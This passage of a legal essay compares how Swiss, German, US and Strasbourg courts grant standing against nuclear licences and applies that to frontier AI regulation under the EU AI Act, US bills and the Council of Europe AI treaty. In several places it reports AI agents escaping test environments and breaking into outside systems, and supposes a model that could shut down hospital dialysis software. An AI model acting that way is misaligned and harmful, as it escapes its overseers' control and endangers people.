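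The court's main reason is also the best answer any court has given to the Mühleberg formula. Swiss law obliges the authorities to act against even small probabilities of a nuclear accident because the damage could be so great. If neighbours had to show a higher probability before a court would hear them, none could enforce that duty, and courts could not review most accident prevention. The threshold for going to court should therefore be no higher than the threshold for the duty unless there is a good reason. The same reasoning would have helped the residents in 1997, since the old Act did not mention imminence either.

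The judges addressed the *actio popularis* briefly, reasoning that the area an accident could affect marks out a limited group of people who have a special connection with the plant. That group may be large. An earlier Swiss judgment on the transport of spent nuclear fuel, reproduced by Omnilex, uses the example of airport noise, which can give very many people standing without turning their appeals into popular actions.

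Hansjörg Seiler, one of the five judges on the panel in 2014, had written in 1997 that it was questionable to make neighbours parties on the basis of risk alone, and the judgment cites him. He had a point, because the extra risk of death from living beside a reactor may well be smaller than many risks that nobody can challenge in court. But the Act requires special precautions against nuclear accidents, and the court was deciding who could enforce that Act.

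In its reasoning, the Supreme Court cited the Milford Haven gas case as authority that Article 8 covers possible accidents, but did not mention either of Strasbourg's nuclear judgments. It left open whether residents of zone 2 have standing. Neighbours remain excluded when the regulator approves individual steps in carrying out a licence, because the statute makes the applicant the only party to that procedure.

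Having standing helped the two neighbours in this case. *AKW Mühleberg*, published by the news site 1815.ch, reports that the Federal Administrative Court later upheld their complaint in part, because nobody had sufficiently proved that the planned measures would prevent damage in an extreme flood.

### One millisievert or a hundred

Beznau's neighbours used the same procedure to challenge the plant's earthquake safety. In 2012 ENSI had accepted the operator's proof that a 10,000-year earthquake would not expose people nearby to a radiation dose of more than 100 millisieverts (mSv). In August 2015 the neighbours asked for a ruling that the correct limit was 1 mSv. The operator's own calculations gave doses above 1 mSv, and an ordinance required a reactor to shut down immediately if it failed to meet the limit.

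The dispute was about which dose limit applied to a 10,000-year earthquake. Swiss radiation rules allowed a dose of at most 1 mSv for accidents with a frequency between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 a year, and 100 mSv for those between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, so the earthquake was exactly on the boundary.

In its *Urteil vom 25. März 2021*, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court (Bundesgericht) chose the higher limit, 100 mSv. The court said that nobody can calculate the frequency of an earthquake exactly, so "10,000-year earthquake" was a metaphor for the strongest earthquake about which scientists could say anything reliable. Swiss regulators had always put that earthquake in the rarest category, where the 100 mSv limit applies. If it belonged in the other category, that limit would never apply to any earthquake, because nobody could model a rarer one.

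But the neighbours won on another point. ENSI had asked only about the rarest earthquake. In the court's example, such an earthquake would cause a dose of 57.8 mSv, well below the 100 mSv limit. A weaker and more frequent earthquake would cause a smaller dose, but it might still be far more than the 1 mSv allowed for that category. The court held that ENSI had used its technical discretion unlawfully by not demanding separate proof for the more frequent kind, and ordered it to obtain that proof unless other reviews had already made this unnecessary.

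The judges did not order a shutdown, because nobody had established that a more frequent earthquake would exceed the limit. Under the wording of the ordinance, at least, the plant would have had to close if it failed the test, but the neighbours had no result to rely on because the regulator had never carried out the test.

The judgment shows that a court can review nuclear safety without deciding which engineers are right. The judges interpreted a rule and checked whether the regulator had asked every question the rule required. The Beznau residents in the 2000 case had wanted this kind of review, and the Swiss government had told the Strasbourg court in the Mühleberg case that such questions were hardly questions of law.

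But the case took more than five and a half years, and the reactors could keep running. Pestalozzi (2018), the neighbours' lawyer, complained while it was pending that politics had suddenly intervened. The government had changed the rules by the time of the judgment. BFE, the Swiss energy office, gives the present limits as 100 mSv for a 10,000-year earthquake and 1 mSv for a 1,000-year one, which settles the boundary question in the operators' favour.

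Legal costs were again an obstacle. The lower court had ordered the neighbours to pay the operator 60,000 francs. The Supreme Court sent that order back for reconsideration and limited its own costs award to 8,000 francs, citing the Aarhus Convention, which requires that environmental litigation not be prohibitively expensive. Swiss law also bars environmental organisations from appealing about radiation, so Greenpeace and two other groups could only support individual residents. In the Strasbourg climate case, by contrast, the court allowed the association, but not the individuals, to bring a claim.

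### Kalkar and Mülheim-Kärlich

In 2014 the Swiss judges wrote that, given how severe a nuclear accident could be, even a remote probability of damage obliges the legislature to protect people. They relied on two decisions that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had made a generation earlier.

The Kalkar decision of August 1978 concerned a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. A neighbour had challenged its first construction permit, and an administrative appeal court asked the Constitutional Court whether the Atomic Energy Act was a sufficient legal basis for such a plant. The Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It held that the state may license a reactor only if, according to the current state of science and technology, serious damage is practically impossible, but that nobody can demand absolute certainty, because that would rule out almost every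 use of technology. Any uncertainty beyond the limits of practical reason is a residual risk that all citizens have to bear.

Under both the German and the Strasbourg approach, a neighbour has to live with some risk of an accident, but the German courts examine the permit before telling her so. She can argue before an administrative court that the authorities have not taken the precautions the Act requires for her protection, and the court then decides whether the remaining risk is residual. The Strasbourg court told the Mühleberg residents that their danger was too remote before any court had examined the permit.

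Mülheim-Kärlich, decided in December 1979, concerned licensing procedure. The authorities had let the builders of a reactor on the Rhine depart from the approved plans without involving the public again. A woman who lived nearby complained to the Constitutional Court that the administrative courts had allowed construction to continue. She lost, but the court accepted her main premise that an authority may violate neighbours' constitutional right to life and health if it ignores procedural rules made to protect them. It reasoned that the state allows the dangerous activity and can protect neighbours partly through the licensing procedure.

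That gives a neighbour a right they can enforce long before an accident is imminent. It resembles the French associations' right to information, but it is stronger because it comes from the right to life. A procedural mistake violates the constitution only if the rule that was broken serves to protect the person relying on it.

### Fifty miles, and "certainly impending"

In the United States, the answer depends on whether the neighbour is before the regulator or a federal court.

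The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds its own hearings on reactor licences, and the Atomic Energy Act opens them to any person whose interest may be affected. In cases about building or operating a power reactor, the NRC presumes that anyone who lives within about 50 miles has standing. That person need not show how an accident would reach them or how likely it is. A company seeking to build a reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland argued that the federal courts were stricter about standing, but the Commission kept the presumption in 2009.

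A circle with a radius of 50 miles covers about 20,000 km², roughly half of Switzerland and some 250 times the area within 5 km of a plant. Besides standing, an American neighbour needs at least one admissible contention, meaning a specific objection to the application that is backed by facts or expert opinion and raises a genuine dispute. General opposition to nuclear power is not enough. An expert report like the one the Beznau residents filed is much closer to meeting this requirement.

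The federal courts are stricter because the Constitution limits them to cases and controversies. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government was likely to intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that they had no standing. It said a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that an objectively reasonable likelihood of injury was not enough. The challengers' claimed injury depended on a chain of guesses about whom the government would target, and how.

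Taken literally, the phrase is at least as demanding as "imminent", and a reactor's neighbour could not meet it by pointing to a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of an accident. But the Court said in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead, and it repeated this alternative in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). In neither case did the Court say how small a risk can be and still count as substantial, or whether the size of the harm matters.

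The Supreme Court had avoided the question in a nuclear case, *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It held that people living near two planned plants had standing because the reactors would warm the lakes they used, and it expressly did not decide whether the possibility of an accident would have been enough. So an American neighbour who loses before the NRC and goes to federal court has a stronger case for standing if she cites routine effects such as warmed water, even if her main concern is an accident.

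Access to the NRC's hearings may also be narrowing. In March 2026, the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) proposed new rules, partly in response to a presidential order to speed up licensing. *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, explains that the proposal would abolish discretionary intervention, which lets the agency admit people who cannot show standing. The NRC said that it had rarely allowed such intervention and that doing so had made no material difference to outcomes. According to Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, the proposal would also separate decisions on standing from decisions on whether contentions are admissible.

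### What a neighbour has to show

All of these systems exclude people who object to nuclear power in general, but by different means. Swiss courts consider how close the challenger lives to the plant. The NRC does too, though much more generously, and also requires a specific objection. German courts ask whether the rule she relies on is meant to protect people like her. None of the three requires her to show that an accident is imminent before she gets a hearing. Only the Strasbourg court and, in a different form, the American federal courts require that.

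Unlike national courts, the Strasbourg court decides what 46 states must provide, so it cannot easily adopt a Swiss emergency zone or an American radius as a general European rule. But it could accept a boundary that the state concerned has already drawn, such as Switzerland's zone 1, which Swiss judges have since used to decide who can sue.

### Did the feared consequences follow?

Switzerland did not see the surge of claimants that Sweden had predicted in *Zander*. Objections to the Mühleberg licence fell from more than 28,000 in the early 1990s, when objectors could not go to court, to about 1,900 in 2008, when they could. Of the 2008 objectors, 116 sued. Two people brought the flood case, and fifteen brought the earthquake case.

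These figures show that a country can open its courts to a reactor's neighbours without being overwhelmed, provided it limits who can sue. They do not prove that access to a court reduces opposition, because most of the early objections were photocopies and the prospect of a bill for 100,000 francs also discourages people. Delay is a more realistic worry than overwhelmed courts. The NRC (2026) says its contested hearings have historically run well past the 12 to 18 months in which it must now finish licensing. In Switzerland the delay mostly hurt the neighbours, because Mühleberg and Beznau were already running.

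Swiss judges have made the nuclear regulator do more work, but they have not closed a reactor. Switzerland had warned that democratic debate would lose its meaning if a court had the last word. A court came closest to having it in March 2012, when the Federal Administrative Court gave the Mühleberg plant fifteen more months to operate, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision before the time was up. Nuklearforum Schweiz's *Kernpunkte 5* (2014), an industry newsletter, reports that the operator itself decided in October 2013 to close the plant in 2019, and that 63.3% of Bernese voters rejected immediate closure the following May. At Beznau, the government rewrote the disputed rule.

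In 1988 Germany's Federal Administrative Court annulled the first construction permit for the Mülheim-Kärlich reactor because the authorities had made mistakes when the plans changed. The finished reactor had been in commercial operation for little more than a year, and it never produced electricity again. The court ruled on the lawfulness of the permit, not on whether Germany should use nuclear power, and other German reactors kept running for decades. The Constitutional Court ruled in favour of the breeder reactor at Kalkar, but politicians abandoned it in 1991 before it had ever started up.

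## What frontier AI rules there are to challenge

Opponents of a frontier AI model could not have brought a case like Mülheim-Kärlich at the end of 2026, because there was no permit to challenge. No member state of the Council of Europe requires a frontier AI licence, and neither does the European Union, the US government or any American state. In some places developers must publish safety plans, report incidents or answer a regulator's questions, but they can train and release a model without official permission.

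China comes closer to a licensing system. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. In practice, they wait for the regulator's approval. But these rules largely concern the content a service may produce, and China is not bound by the Convention.

### The EU Commission's powers over models

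The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes a general-purpose model, which is the trained software, from a system, which is a product built on it, such as a chatbot. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists loss of control, cyber offence and chemical, biological or nuclear incidents among these risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, but does not have to apply for permission or wait for a reply.

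Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information under Article 91 and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model under Article 92. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. One set covered safety, security and independent evaluation. The Commission has not publicly named the companies that received it.

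The strongest power is in Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to the model in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Under a licensing law, a company cannot start until the authority decides, so there is a decision that somebody might contest for every model. The AI Act lets the company carry on until the Commission intervenes, so there may be no decision to contest if the Commission does nothing.

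Two of the Commission's possible decisions resemble a licence. If a provider offers to take safety measures, the Commission can make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The Federal Council did something similar at Mühleberg when it imposed conditions and let the reactor run. The Commission can also accept a provider's argument that a model above the computing threshold poses no systemic risk, which releases the provider from the stricter duties. Someone who thought the model was dangerous would have good reason to contest either decision.

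The Act gives her little help. Anyone may complain to a national market surveillance authority about a breach, but those authorities do not supervise general-purpose models. Under Article 89, only companies that build their own products on these models have a right to complain about them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports a Commission official as saying that the AI Office would monitor concerns raised by EU citizens. A citizen can write to the office, but nothing in the Act obliges it to open an investigation in response.

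People have more rights to challenge finished products. In December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that, according to the Commission, individuals can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court. These rights are easy to justify because the victim of such an image is identifiable and has already been harmed. A person who fears that a model will help somebody build a weapon is not an identifiable victim and has not yet been harmed.

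### State laws, a voluntary accord and no British bill

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can also report incidents, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties. Neither SB 53 nor the state's other AI statutes, on summaries of training data and on marking AI-generated content, provides for safety approval.

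New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on the attorney general. It requires developers to register, which is the closest thing to a licence in any of these laws. The state learns who is building the models, but no official has to find a model safe, so a neighbour who challenged a registration would gain very little even if she won. Illinois's SB 315 does not require a licence either.

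All three laws may soon change or be replaced. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a package of federal bills would, for three years, replace state rules on how companies build models, and that the three states' frontier safety laws would become a federal matter.

The main federal measure in the United States is an accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a Common Dreams opinion piece that argues for licensing, points out that the accord is voluntary and non-binding, and that the country has no licensing, no compulsory independent testing before release and no legal authority to halt a dangerous model. If a company broke the accord, an outsider would have no official decision to challenge.

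The last part of that claim needs qualifying, because the US government has already restricted particular models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a standoff over export controls on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ended when the administration lifted the controls. However, export law concerns who abroad may receive a technology, not whether the model is safe for people living near a laboratory or using the product.

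The United Kingdom matters more for Strasbourg because it is bound by the Convention, is outside the EU and has a major AI industry. Its government has not introduced a frontier AI bill. A British resident could ask ministers to propose one and seek judicial review if they refused, but British judges do not order ministers to put legislation before Parliament.

### Licensing bills in Congress

The most concrete licensing proposals are American. In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that training produces) on request. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a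 day.

The bill would not require the department to approve anything, although the scheme resembles a licence. A developer complies by participating and supplying what the department asks for. The department then gives the developer a report on the risks, but the bill does not prohibit deployment if the report is unfavourable. Members of the public get no right to object, complain or sue, and much of the testing would be classified. Within 360 days, the department must recommend to Congress a permanent system, including licensing requirements. The bill's sponsors were still asking for a vote in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

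The bill also defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, running partly on an unreleased prototype, escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A ban on unapproved deployment would not have covered that test, so people who fear accidents inside a laboratory would need rules requiring a licence for training or testing.

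The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would license the organisations that assess AI companies, not the models. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The wording is close to the Mühleberg formula, but it would limit when the government can act, whereas imminence in Strasbourg limits who can go to court. Anyone who wanted to force the secretary to act would still have to prove that the danger was imminent, the same problem the Swiss residents faced. By December Trahan was rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

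Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This would give the government a power to intervene, as in the EU.

Only the bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would create a full frontier AI licence. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that companies would then need authorisation to develop or distribute the most advanced models, and approval for each model before deployment. Each approval would be an official decision about one model, much like a reactor licence. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* gives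 the threshold as 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of that in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

The press accounts of the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders–Casar bill mention no right for outsiders to object. Outsiders might not need one, because general American administrative law lets people adversely affected by a federal agency's decisions challenge them, but they would still have to meet the federal courts' strict standing rules.

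None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any not passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain because Democrats will not control the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

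### Attacking a licence and demanding one

Opponents of frontier AI might bring two different kinds of complaint. The first is against a licence that an authority has granted, where a court can check whether officials correctly applied the statute to a particular model. The Mühleberg and Beznau residents wanted this kind of review.

Or they might complain that the law lets companies release such models without a licence. They would then have no application to oppose, and a judge would usually have no statutory condition to check. Article 6 is of little use, because it depends on a right in national law and does not cover demands for new legislation. They would have to argue that the state's duty to protect life under Article 2, or private life and the home under Article 8, requires a licensing system. Even if they proved the existing rules inadequate, the state could answer that it preferred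 to use compulsory audits or strict liability instead. The Austrian applicants who demanded a ban on fossil fuels failed partly for that reason.

Under the law as it stood in late 2026, almost any complaint in Europe would have to be of the second kind. The EU is a partial exception, because the Commission already has the power to take a model off the market. A complaint that it should use that power asks it to enforce existing law, which courts accept more readily than a demand for new law. But the Strasbourg court cannot hear a complaint against the Commission.

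### Whose decisions the Strasbourg court can review

The United States is not a party to the Convention, so if it licensed a model, nobody could challenge the licence in Strasbourg, however much harm the model did in Europe.

The EU is legally obliged to join the Convention but has not done so. The EU's Court of Justice blocked a first agreement in 2014. Negotiators provisionally agreed on a new one in March 2023, and in November 2025 the Commission asked the Court of Justice whether it was compatible with EU law (ECHR Blog, 2025). The EU and all Council of Europe member states would then have to ratify it, according to *EU Accession to the ECHR*.

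Until that happens, an applicant might complain against the EU's member states. The Strasbourg court rejected such a complaint in *Connolly v. 15 Member States* (2008), brought by a dismissed Commission official who objected to the procedure in the EU's own courts. No member state had taken part in the events he complained about, so none was responsible for them. If the Commission alone decided to leave a model on the market, a German resident's complaint against Germany would probably fail for the same reason.

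A member state can be responsible for its own acts, but *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005) gives it a strong defence when EU law required them. Ireland had impounded an aircraft because an EU regulation left it no choice. The Court presumed that Ireland had respected the Convention, since the EU generally protects rights to an equivalent standard, and said that only a manifest deficiency in the protection of rights could rebut the presumption. The presumption does not cover choices that EU law leaves to the state, so a complaint about how a national authority supervised a particular AI product would have a better chance.

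People outside a state's territory face a further obstacle. Under Article 1, a state must secure Convention rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction", which mainly means people on its territory. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), six young people in Portugal complained that 33 states were doing too little about climate change. They argued that each state controlled their interests because it controlled the emissions from its territory. The Grand Chamber accepted that states have ultimate control over such emissions, but held that jurisdiction over people abroad requires control over the people themselves, not just over their interests. Otherwise a state could owe duties to people almost anywhere in the world, without being able to foresee to whom.

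Only Portugal had jurisdiction over the applicants, and their complaint against Portugal failed because they had not gone to the Portuguese courts first. They had argued that climate change was too urgent and too international for them to have to start in the national courts. People who fear frontier AI could make the same argument about AI, but the Court would probably reject it too.

The ruling does not prevent a woman in Norway from complaining about what Norway itself allows. A frontier AI company, unlike a foreign power station, usually sells its product in the country where the complainant lives, and her government can regulate sales in Norway even if the company trained the model in California. But an order from Norway would protect her only against dangers that depend on those sales. It would do little about an agent that escaped from a foreign laboratory and attacked Norwegian computers.

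### Direct and individual concern

A resident who wants to challenge the Commission has to use the EU's own courts in Luxembourg. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, a company can challenge a decision addressed to it, so a developer could sue if the Commission ordered it to withdraw a model. Anyone else must normally show that the decision is of direct and individual concern to them.

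Direct concern means that the decision itself changes her legal position. Individual concern is harder to prove. In *Plaumann v. Commission* (1963), the Court of Justice held that the decision must affect an applicant because of attributes peculiar to her, or circumstances that distinguish her from everybody else, and so single her out just as it does the person it is addressed to. Plaumann, a clementine importer, lost because any trader could import clementines.

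The EU courts have applied this rule to dangers much like those in the Strasbourg cases. In *Danielsson v. Commission* (1995), residents of French Polynesia contested the Commission's handling of the French nuclear tests under the Euratom treaty. The judge considered them no different from other residents of the area, even if the tests might harm them personally. In *Greenpeace v. Commission* (1998), people living near two planned power stations in the Canary Islands lost for a similar reason. In *Carvalho v. Parliament and Council* (2021), families argued that climate change affected each of them differently, but the Court of Justice held that this did not make the EU's emissions rules of individual concern to them.

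This test is stricter than the Strasbourg one when many people share the same danger. In Strasbourg, a neighbour with good enough evidence might show a personal danger even if 10,000 other people shared it. Under *Plaumann*, sharing the danger weakens the neighbour's case, because applicants must show that the decision affects them differently from everyone else. If a model threatened everyone in Europe, the threat would not single anyone out, so the most dangerous decision the Commission could take would be among the hardest to challenge. The rule stops the whole population from suing over every general measure, but it applies however serious the harm is.

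The Court of Justice has often answered that people can sue in their national courts, which can refer questions of EU law to it. That answer was reasonable for the Canary Islands power stations, which Spanish authorities had authorised. It works badly for general-purpose models, because the Commission alone supervises them and there is usually no national decision to challenge.

The EU could change this by statute, as it has done for the environment. Environmental organisations can ask the Commission to review its decisions under environmental law and can go to court if they disagree with the answer. Since 2023, groups of at least 4,000 people from five member states have also been able to ask for this review. The AI Act contains no similar procedure.

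### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe (2024) has also opened a separate treaty for signature, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Article 14 requires states to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI. Affected people must be able to complain to a competent authority and get enough information to contest decisions made with an AI system or, where appropriate, the use of the system itself.

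These provisions are better suited to someone denied a benefit by an algorithm than to someone who fears a catastrophe. They concern violations "resulting from" AI activities and require remedies only to the extent that a state's other international obligations already do. A claimant whose case the Strasbourg court rejected because the danger was too remote could hardly use Article 14 to get round that ruling. The treaty also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, and lets states exempt national security.

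Article 16 is more promising because it covers potential harm. States must take measures to identify and prevent risks, considering their severity and probability, and must require testing before first use "where appropriate". They must also assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban. The article does not require states to license models, but a claimant could cite it as evidence of what European governments consider reasonable precautions.

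She could not yet rely on the treaty as binding law, because it needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records only the EU's ratification by late October 2026, and the EU is not a member state. Switzerland, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed but not ratified.

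The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, which gives individuals no formal right to complain about a general-purpose model. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations, including those on remedies, to private companies directly. Individuals will not be able to take a state to an international court under the treaty, even once it is in force, because it leaves supervision to periodic reports and a conference of member governments.

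## Three challenges to a frontier AI licence, tested

Suppose a state bound by the Convention requires a licence for frontier AI models. A minister must refuse the licence or attach conditions where necessary to protect people's lives, health or property, and a developer that meets the legal requirements is entitled to a licence. Anyone may object. The minister decides on both the application and the objections, and nobody can appeal to a court. Apart from the technology, this procedure is nearly the same as Swiss nuclear licensing in the 1990s. Suppose also that EU law does not apply, and that the minister has granted a two-year licence for a model and given reasons for rejecting every objection.

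Three objectors complain to the Strasbourg court that no court has heard them. The first is a citizen who fears that people will lose control of AI. The second is a dialysis patient whose hospital network is named in the government's own evaluation of the model as one it could break into. The third is an association that the licensing law entitles to see the safety file and take part in the procedure.

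### The garage owner who got a court

If the minister had refused the licence, the developer would very probably have a right to a court. The precedent is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Benthem v. the Netherlands* (1985), in which a garage owner in the Dutch village of Noordwolde wanted to sell liquid petroleum gas from an eight-cubic-metre tank. Three neighbours feared that lightning would cause a fire and an explosion. In August 1976 the municipality licensed the tank, subject to 56 conditions. The regional health inspector thought the houses were too close and appealed to the Crown, meaning the monarch acting with a responsible minister.

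While the appeal was pending, the ministry adopted a stricter provisional standard that allowed no more than 25 houses within 150 metres of such a tank and none within 25 metres. It also advised caution until a study was finished. Albert Benthem, the garage owner, objected that the standard had no sound technical basis. The Crown cancelled his licence in June 1979, and no court could review its decision.

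The Court held by eleven votes to six that Article 6 applied and that the Netherlands had violated it. The appeal was directly decisive because it could and did take away Benthem's licence. His right was civil because he needed the licence for part of his business and could transfer it. The Dutch government argued that he could have sold gas from another site, but the Court answered that moving might have reduced the value of the business and disrupted his dealings with customers and suppliers. The six dissenters thought the dispute concerned only the interests of the community and had only remote consequences for Benthem's own rights.

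A frontier AI developer fits the majority's reasoning easily, since it needs the licence to sell its product and a refusal takes effect at once. Its claim could still fail if the law gave the minister complete discretion, because it might then have no arguable right to a licence. The Dutch statute allowed refusal only on listed grounds, and so does the imaginary AI statute. The Court also applied Article 6 to an individual landowner who contested the designation of his land as a protected natural site, according to a summary of *Oerlemans v. the Netherlands* on InforMEA, a database of environmental law.

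Benthem did not have to prove anything about the danger to get his hearing. If the Crown had let him keep the tank and his neighbours had gone to Strasbourg instead, they would have had to show under the Mühleberg formula that an explosion was imminent. In either case, a judge would have had to decide how close to houses a gas tank can safely stand.

One reason to treat the company and the neighbours differently is that a refusal is certain to deprive the company of a licence, while a grant only puts the neighbours at risk of harm. But this is bad for licensing, because courts can correct a minister only for being too cautious. The company will sue over a refusal, but nobody can sue over a grant that was too lenient. Objectors might be able to join the company's lawsuit, but the company will sue only if the minister has already refused the licence, as the objectors wanted.

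### What the objectors can show without much difficulty

The three objectors can probably satisfy the first three questions under Article 6. The imaginary statute protects people's lives and health, as section 5 did in Switzerland, so it arguably gives the citizen and the patient a right under national law. This would be much harder to argue if the statute mentioned only public safety or national security. The association has a more specific right, to see the safety file and comment on it.

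The right must also be civil. The patient's clearly is, since it concerns her physical integrity. Many people who worry about losing control of AI also worry about democracy and self-government, but Article 6 does not cover political rights, so the citizen should rely on the risk to her life and health. In *Pierre-Bloch v. France* (1997), the Court held that even a politician's dispute over keeping his seat in parliament fell outside Article 6. The association can rely on *Burestop 55*, the French nuclear waste case, in which the Court applied Article 6 to associations' rights to information and participation.

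The dispute is probably genuine and serious too, because the minister admitted the objections and gave reasons for rejecting them. A judge could check whether the developer had supplied the safety evidence that the statute required. That check would not involve predicting the future of AI, so a judge could make it even if loss of control is too speculative to rule on, as the government might argue.

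### A danger to everybody

The citizen fails on the fourth question, whether the outcome is directly decisive for her right.

She has respectable evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, examined scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Some of the experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into the systems of outside organisations.

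The expert report would help her in Germany, where the Constitutional Court rejected the complaint against the collider because the complainant had no coherent account of how the disaster would happen. It might hurt her in Strasbourg, because in *Tauira*, the case about French nuclear tests, the Commission would not let the applicants rely on a danger that scientists strongly disputed. The 2026 incidents are better evidence because they happened, and they show that an agent can act well outside the limits its developer has set. But they were limited intrusions into computer systems, several steps short of a permanent loss of control that kills people.

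She could also cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic. He said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. If a judge read this as a 25% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over 25 years, the risk would be about 1.1% a year, more than a thousand times the 1 in 100,000 used earlier for a reactor's core damage. Even if the licensed model accounted for only a hundredth of that risk, its share would be about 1 in 8,700 a year.

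On those figures, the citizen has a stronger case than anyone at Mühleberg or Beznau. But Amodei's remark, as reported, does not define a bad outcome, give a date or concern any particular model, so the 25 years and the hundredth are both invented. An engineer can trace a reactor estimate back to the failure rates of pumps and valves, and an opponent can challenge each step. Nobody can check a chief executive's overall impression in that way. The remark still has some value as evidence, because he has a financial interest in people believing that his product is safe, although it could also promote the product by making it seem powerful.

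Whether a better estimate would help her depends on what "personally" means in the Mühleberg formula. If the danger only has to reach her, a high estimate helps a great deal, because in a catastrophe that kills everyone her chance of dying equals the chance of the catastrophe. If she has to be more exposed than other people, no estimate can help, because even a probability of 100% would not set her apart. The climate judgment suggests that the second requirement is a real obstacle, since the four Swiss women lost even though the Court accepted that much of the harm from climate change was virtually certain.

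She would also face the same problem as the Beznau residents. She fears advanced AI as such, so the government can cite their case and argue that she really wants a decision of principle about the technology.

The US District Court for the District of Hawaii has already dealt with a claimant much like her. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate, sought to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could demonstrate comprehensive safety measures. The judge dismissed his complaint for lack of standing. She noted that many of the harms he described "could" or "may" happen, and found none that was certainly impending. She quoted an earlier ruling that had reminded people with similar fears that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". Hunt had also not shown that the harms would affect him differently from other residents. He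 argued that his expertise gave him a personal interest, but expertise does not give a claimant standing in federal court.

She let Hunt amend most of his claims. OpenAI responded to his next attempt in October 2025 by arguing that possible future harm still did not count as an injury, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). The objections to his case are close to those the citizen would face in Strasbourg, although American standing rules differ from Article 6 and Hunt was suing a company and had no licence to contest. The citizen's defeat in Strasbourg is about as safe a prediction as this case-law allows.

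### The patient in the evaluation

The patient comes much closer. She has dialysis three times a week in the network the evaluators named. Suppose the evaluators built a copy of the network's systems and found that the model could shut down the treatment software without human help in a third of its attempts.

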